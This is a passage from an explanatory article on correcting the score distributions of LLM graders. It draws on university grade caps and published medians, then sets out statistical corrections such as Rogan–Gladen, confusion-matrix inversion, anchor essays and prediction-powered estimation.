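Many employers recommend a distribution instead of imposing one, much as an operator might state target shares in an LLM grader's prompt. The multinational recommended giving at most 5% of employees the top grade, at most 25% the second, about 60% the third and at most 10% the bottom two combined. According to Kampkötter and Sliwka, managers gave more than 65% the third grade, more than 30% the second, under 5% the fourth and almost nobody the fifth. The managers came fairly close to the recommendation in the middle of the scale but largely avoided the bottom grades.

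This doesn't show what effect the recommendation had, because there was no comparison group without one. The recommendation may also have been wrong about the staff.

Larger firms often add a meeting in which managers discuss the grades of 60 or 80 employees together. Fixed shares are easier to apply to a pooled group than to several small ones, and the same is true of batches scored by an LLM grader. The meetings also let managers bargain over whose staff get the top grades, which doesn't happen when a program combines scores from several batches.

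Knowing how others grade can also change a grader's behaviour. *Information and Inflation* studied Occidental College, a small American college that began telling instructors the average grades across campus. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses where they had been below average than in courses where they had been above it. The information narrowed the gap in grades between courses, largely by making the stricter graders more generous.

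Cornell University gave students similar information when it began publishing each course's median grade online in 1998. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) explains that the university hoped to encourage students to take strictly graded courses by recognizing good work in them. Instead, more students chose lenient courses and grade inflation accelerated. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Includes Median Grades on Students’ Transcripts* reports that the university added the medians to transcripts in 2008 and took them off its website in 2011. By early 2024 it had dropped them from transcripts as well, according to the blog NeuroDojo (2024).

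A model in *Degrading the Grade* (Morrill, 2026) helps explain why the audience matters. Morrill starts with two instructors who taught the same economics course at North Carolina State University in the same term. One gave As to 17% of students and the other to more than 80%. In the model, instructors weigh doing the job properly against better student evaluations, class size and the effort of careful grading. Penalising them for departing from the department's average narrows the differences between them but leaves the average unchanged, while giving students the same information widens the differences.

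An operator with several LLM graders could likewise pull each one toward the group's average. That would make their scores more consistent, but it wouldn't correct them if all the graders were too generous. Cornell's students could switch to a lenient grader themselves. For chatbot answers, the people who build the chatbots can make that switch.

### What a cap did at Wellesley

The best evidence from universities comes from Wellesley, a selective women's college near Boston. From autumn 2004, average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students were not supposed to exceed 3.33, or a B+. Professors could exceed the limit if they explained why in a letter. The cap limited the average but not the share of students who got each grade, so a professor could have kept giving many As by also giving some very low grades.

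*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared departments that had to lower their grades with those, mostly in the sciences, that already met the cap. This comparison separates the policy's effect from the effects of college-wide changes. Before the cap, about 29% of grades in the affected departments were straight As. That share fell by 14 percentage points relative to the other departments, and the share of B-range grades rose by 17. Very low grades didn't become more common.

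The cap may also have revealed differences that high grades had hidden. The average relative fall was 0.17 grade points, but it was 0.33 for students with the lowest scores on Wellesley's quantitative reasoning test and 0.36 for Black students. Butcher and colleagues think this could be because grades had been bunched near the top, so students with the weakest A-minuses fell the most when the cap spread grades out. They also acknowledge that greater pressure over grades may have harmed some students' performance.

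The first explanation has a counterpart in LLM grading, but only if the grader can tell apart the answers that it scores alike.

The cap had substantial side effects. Enrolment in the affected departments' capped courses fell by about 19% relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which had no cap, didn't change at first, which is further evidence that the cap was responsible. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by five percentage points, from about 61%. Because these students could choose other courses, we can infer little about a model from their reactions.

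### The new caps on A grades

Princeton set a different kind of target, that no more than 35% of a department's grades should be As. Inside Higher Ed reported that Princeton's president later agreed that the numerical targets "were undermining our goals". A review by Harvard (2023) found that quotas and published medians at similar universities had generally led to negative unintended consequences.

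Harvard's faculty voted for a cap anyway in May 2026, by 458 to 201. Starting in autumn 2027, As in each course will be limited to 20% of the students plus four. The share of straight As among undergraduate grades had risen from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. In a student survey, 85% of respondents had opposed the idea. Yale is considering a cap too, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

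Harvard's rule sets a maximum number of As, so instructors can give fewer, and it doesn't limit A-minuses. The extra four As make the rule much looser in small classes. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* says instructors can award up to six As in a ten-student seminar and 34 in a 150-student lecture course. If the same 150 students were in 15 ten-student seminars, they could receive 90. The allowance protects small groups from some unfair results, but it makes the overall share of As depend on how the university divides students into classes.

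There are no results yet from Harvard's cap on A's, which the university plans to review after three years, but some instructors are already changing their assessments. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) describes trying to design exams for a course on happiness so that top marks stay within the limit but everyone who does truly excellent work can still get an A-minus. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that some performance-based courses are replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures and that others may drop letter grades.

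An operator with too many 9s and 10s could also make the assessment harder by writing a more demanding description of a 10. Unlike a quota, a written description gives a 10 a fixed meaning.

The objection that applies most directly to LLM graders concerns the comparison group. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the editorial board of the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson argues that a common grading standard doesn't require a common grade distribution. It points to courses such as Mathematics 55, which students enter only with substantial preparation. A student there might miss an A for work that would stand out in another course. A chatbot answer can likewise miss a top score if the operator has already filtered out the weak answers.

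For England's national exams, exam boards adjust the target share for each grade to the group taking the exam. Under an approach called comparable outcomes, they keep the shares close to past years' if the students appear to be of similar ability, while a stronger group can get more top grades. For GCSEs, which most students take at 16, the boards have used the group's test results from age 11 to predict the shares, and senior examiners check work near the grade boundaries.

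The prediction can still miss improvements after age 11, such as those from better teaching in secondary schools. Since 2017, a sample of students has therefore taken a separate National Reference Test in English and mathematics, which uses largely the same questions each year. If performance on that test rises, the regulator has evidence, independent of the grades, for allowing more high grades.

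## Estimating the true shares from human-checked samples

An operator who has some human scores can estimate the true shares instead of assuming a target distribution. The human scores show how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, and the operator can use those error rates to correct the grader's shares. The correction applies to the shares across the whole set and doesn't change the grade of any single item.

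### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and θ is the true share of good ones. Let q1 be the share of good answers that the grader calls good, and q0 the share of bad answers that it calls bad. The grader's "good" labels then include good answers that it recognises and bad answers that it mistakes for good:

observed share = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

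θ = (observed share + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders, and its main example is a grader with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9. If half the answers are good, this grader correctly calls 45% of all answers good and wrongly calls another 15% good, so it reports 60%. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

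The size and direction of the error depend on the true share. The same grader reports 36% when 10% of answers are good, 75% when 75% are good, and 90% when all of them are good. If the chatbot improves from 20% good answers to 50%, the raw share rises only from 42% to 60%. Correcting the raw shares recovers the full 30-point improvement, which a fixed quota would hide completely.

False positives matter most when a band is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of posts break a rule. If the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it reports a share of 0.19%, and about half of its flags are false.

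Corrections can be large in practice too. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. The researchers used human reviews to simulate the effect of the model's errors, which lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

The formula can't estimate a band's true share if the grader never uses that band. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the LLM grader flagged none. When the observed share is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true share is.

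### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. A perfect grader has a J of 1. When J is 0, the grader labels good and bad answers "good" at the same rate, so the observed share contains no information about the true share.

Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. If the observed share is off by two points, the corrected share is off by 3.3 points when J is 0.6 and by 20 points when J is 0.1. The operator also has to estimate q0 and q1 from a limited anchor set. Taking all of this into account, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

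[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items that only the grader scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good items in the anchor set. With 100 bad and 100 good anchor items, the example grader gives a 95% interval of about ±9 percentage points around a true share of 50%, even if it has graded an unlimited number of answers. An operator who had people label 200 random answers and ignored the grader would get about ±7 points.

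A grader therefore has to be quite accurate before this correction beats counting the human labels alone. If half the answers are good and the grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones, Lee and colleagues' condition requires the grader to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven models they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

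### More than two bands

With several bands, a table of error rates called a confusion matrix takes the place of q0 and q1. Each column shows how the grader distributes the items that truly belong in one band. If C is this matrix, then

observed shares = C × true shares, so true shares = C⁻¹ × observed shares

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that overuses the middle of a six-point conference review scale. It scored 1,000 papers, and 200 others formed the anchor set. These are the average results over ten runs:

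| Score | True number | Grader's raw number | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| Weak Reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| Weak Accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| Strong Accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

The correction brought the average closer to the truth in every band except the highest, where it made almost no difference, but it also made single runs much noisier. The published standard errors imply that the corrected number of Weak Rejects typically varied by about 37 papers from run to run, while the raw number varied by about 11. An operator who makes the correction only once could therefore get a number further from the truth in that band than the raw number.

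The noise comes from estimating 30 separate error rates. If only 5% of papers are Strong Rejects, a random anchor set of 200 contains about ten of them. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare bands or assuming that the grader confuses only nearby bands.

### When the base rate changes

An operator can reuse an old anchor set after the true shares change, provided the grader's errors given the true label stay the same. In the two-band case, q0 and q1 must be the same for the new answers as for the anchor set, but the share of good answers can differ.

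Many other corrections assume instead that a given score means the same thing in the new answers as in the anchor set. Suppose half the answers in the anchor set are good but only 20% of the new ones are, and the example grader's error rates haven't changed. The grader then labels 42% of the new answers good.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Use the human share from the anchor set | 50% |
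| Use the grader's raw share | 42% |
| Assume each label means what it meant in the anchor set | 39% |
| Subtract the grader's average excess in the anchor set (10 points) | 32% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% |

Of the answers that the grader called good, 75% really were good in the anchor set but only 43% are in the new set, because the new set has more bad answers to mistake for good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label is correct depends on the base rate as well as on the grader. The same problem affects any fixed conversion from grader scores to human scores, including quantile matching on an anchor set.

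### When the grader's errors change too

A grader's error rates can also depend on which system produced the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, although Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points.

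| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared anchor set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate anchor sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting the scores with a shared anchor set made the comparison worse than leaving them alone, and the resulting interval led to a confident choice of the wrong model. Separate anchor sets prevented that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

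A mismatch between the anchor set and the new answers does the most damage when J is small, because the formula also magnifies the error it causes. Suppose half the new answers are bad, and the grader wrongly passes ten percentage points more of them than it did in the anchor set. The observed share then rises by five points, but the corrected share rises by about eight points if J is 0.6 and by 50 if J is 0.1.

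Checking J for each model can reveal a problem with a shared correction, but it can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

Errors can also change between tasks. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 LLM graders estimate the probability that answers were correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summarisation and code. They fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, making 1,176 such transfers. Platt scaling made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of the 448 transfers in the main set. Fitting it on 16 labelled answers from the new area cut this to 12%. A simpler correction, which divides the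 log-odds by a single number, made the probabilities less accurate in 13% of transfers when fitted on the old area and 9% when fitted on the new one.

Afrin and Shihab also tried Saerens and colleagues' correction for a changed base rate. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed, but it made results worse in 49% of the real transfers. This suggests that moving to a new kind of task usually changes the grader's errors as well as the base rate. If so, the Rogan–Gladen correction would fail too. The evidence is limited because 12 of the 13 graders had 9 billion parameters or fewer and each test used only 24 answers. It also concerns the probabilities for single answers, not the shares in a whole set.

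If error rates differ between recognisable groups, such as short and long answers, the operator can correct each group separately and then combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method for such groups. Many projects use a single pair of error rates anyway. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that error rates are constant as a limitation.

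### What anchor essays can and can't fix

Anchor sets can also correct numerical scores. The August 2026 audit *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000, three times each. The author preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). An operator who chose between them by correlation would miss this 219-point gap. On a separate set of American essays, the models' averages spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

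Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while upgrading from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. Changing the rubric from five separate scores to one overall score also changed some models' severity on the same essays by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

The tests of anchor essays are exploratory because they came after registration. The simplest correction shifts all of a model's scores by its average difference from the human scores on the anchor essays. Averaged over the models, the typical error was 191 points without correction, 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Thirty essays gave more than 90% of the improvement that 100 gave, but even 100 left 84% of the original error. Shifting the scores can't resolve disagreements about which essays are better.

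Group results improved much more than individual scores. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good groups of students, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. Using a separate set of 100 anchor essays for each version removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

Pass rates show the same contrast. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, so its pass rate was 55 percentage points too low. After a shift based on 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the pass rate was only six points too high, but 26% of the essays still had the wrong result.

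### Prediction-powered estimation

If people can label a random sample of the current work, a method called prediction-powered estimation is usually more precise than Rogan–Gladen. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader to reduce their sampling error:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (grader's average on all other items − grader's average in the sample)

If the sample contains unusually good answers, the grader's average will probably be higher there too, and the second term pulls the estimate back down. The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the human ones. For a useless grader, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen would divide by a J close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version, with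 λ fixed at 1, has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. For the example grader and 200 random human labels, the best λ gives an interval of about ±5.5 points, compared with ±7 for the human labels alone and ±9 for Rogan–Gladen.

The gain from adding the grader's scores depends on their squared correlation with the human ones. With unlimited graded items, a squared correlation of 0.4 makes each human label count as about 1.7 labels. Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 0.4 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The essay graders' squared correlations are between 0.22 and 0.31. In Lyu and Thompson's workplace audit the highest was 0.085, so adding the grader's scores barely improved on the human sample alone.

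In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) measured the gain on Amazon search results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error of the share of relevant results was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 3,000 more queries reduced it to 3.67, about what 1.5 times as many human labels would achieve. With 60,000 extra queries, there was no gain. More graded items shouldn't make the estimate worse, so results from so few human labels are probably noisy.

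Prediction-powered estimation needs a new human sample whenever the work changes. Using the old anchor set from the earlier example, it would have estimated the share of good answers at 32% or 39%, depending on λ, when the true share was 20%. In Fiedler's biology comparison, which used separate samples for the two models, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, below the interval.

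### Fit, monitor, refit and report

These results favour fitting the correction on a random sample of the work the operator wants to describe, with a separate sample for each system in a comparison. The sample should include answers the grader scored well, because flagged answers alone can't reveal the defects the grader missed. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, but a useful interval usually requires many more. If new labels are unavailable and only the base rate is likely to have changed, Rogan–Gladen with an old anchor set is the better fallback.

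The operator then has to monitor both the grader and the work. Rescoring a fixed set of answers shows whether the grader has changed. The 20-essay check in *LLM Judges as Raters* can miss small changes, and reliably detecting a shift of 19 points took about 100 essays. A fixed set can't show whether the grader makes different errors on new kinds of answers, so the operator also needs a small, fresh sample of answers scored by humans from each new system or period, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend, to check whether the corrected scores still match the human ones on average.

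If either check fails, or the rubric or type of task changes, the operator should refit the correction. A few labels can improve a simple correction, but they are not enough to estimate a share precisely. Sixteen labels helped in Afrin and Shihab's tests, but on their own they would leave a share near 50% uncertain by about 24 points in either direction.

The final report should give an interval for each share that accounts for the limited size of both the graded set and the human-checked sample. Fiedler also recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each system and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. Raw scores can mislead even when the grader agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

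Even a correct interval does not account for disagreement between the human annotators. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to label Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model classified 23.3% of them as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% with the agreed reference labels, 12.7% with only the first annotator's labels, and 24.0% with only the second's.
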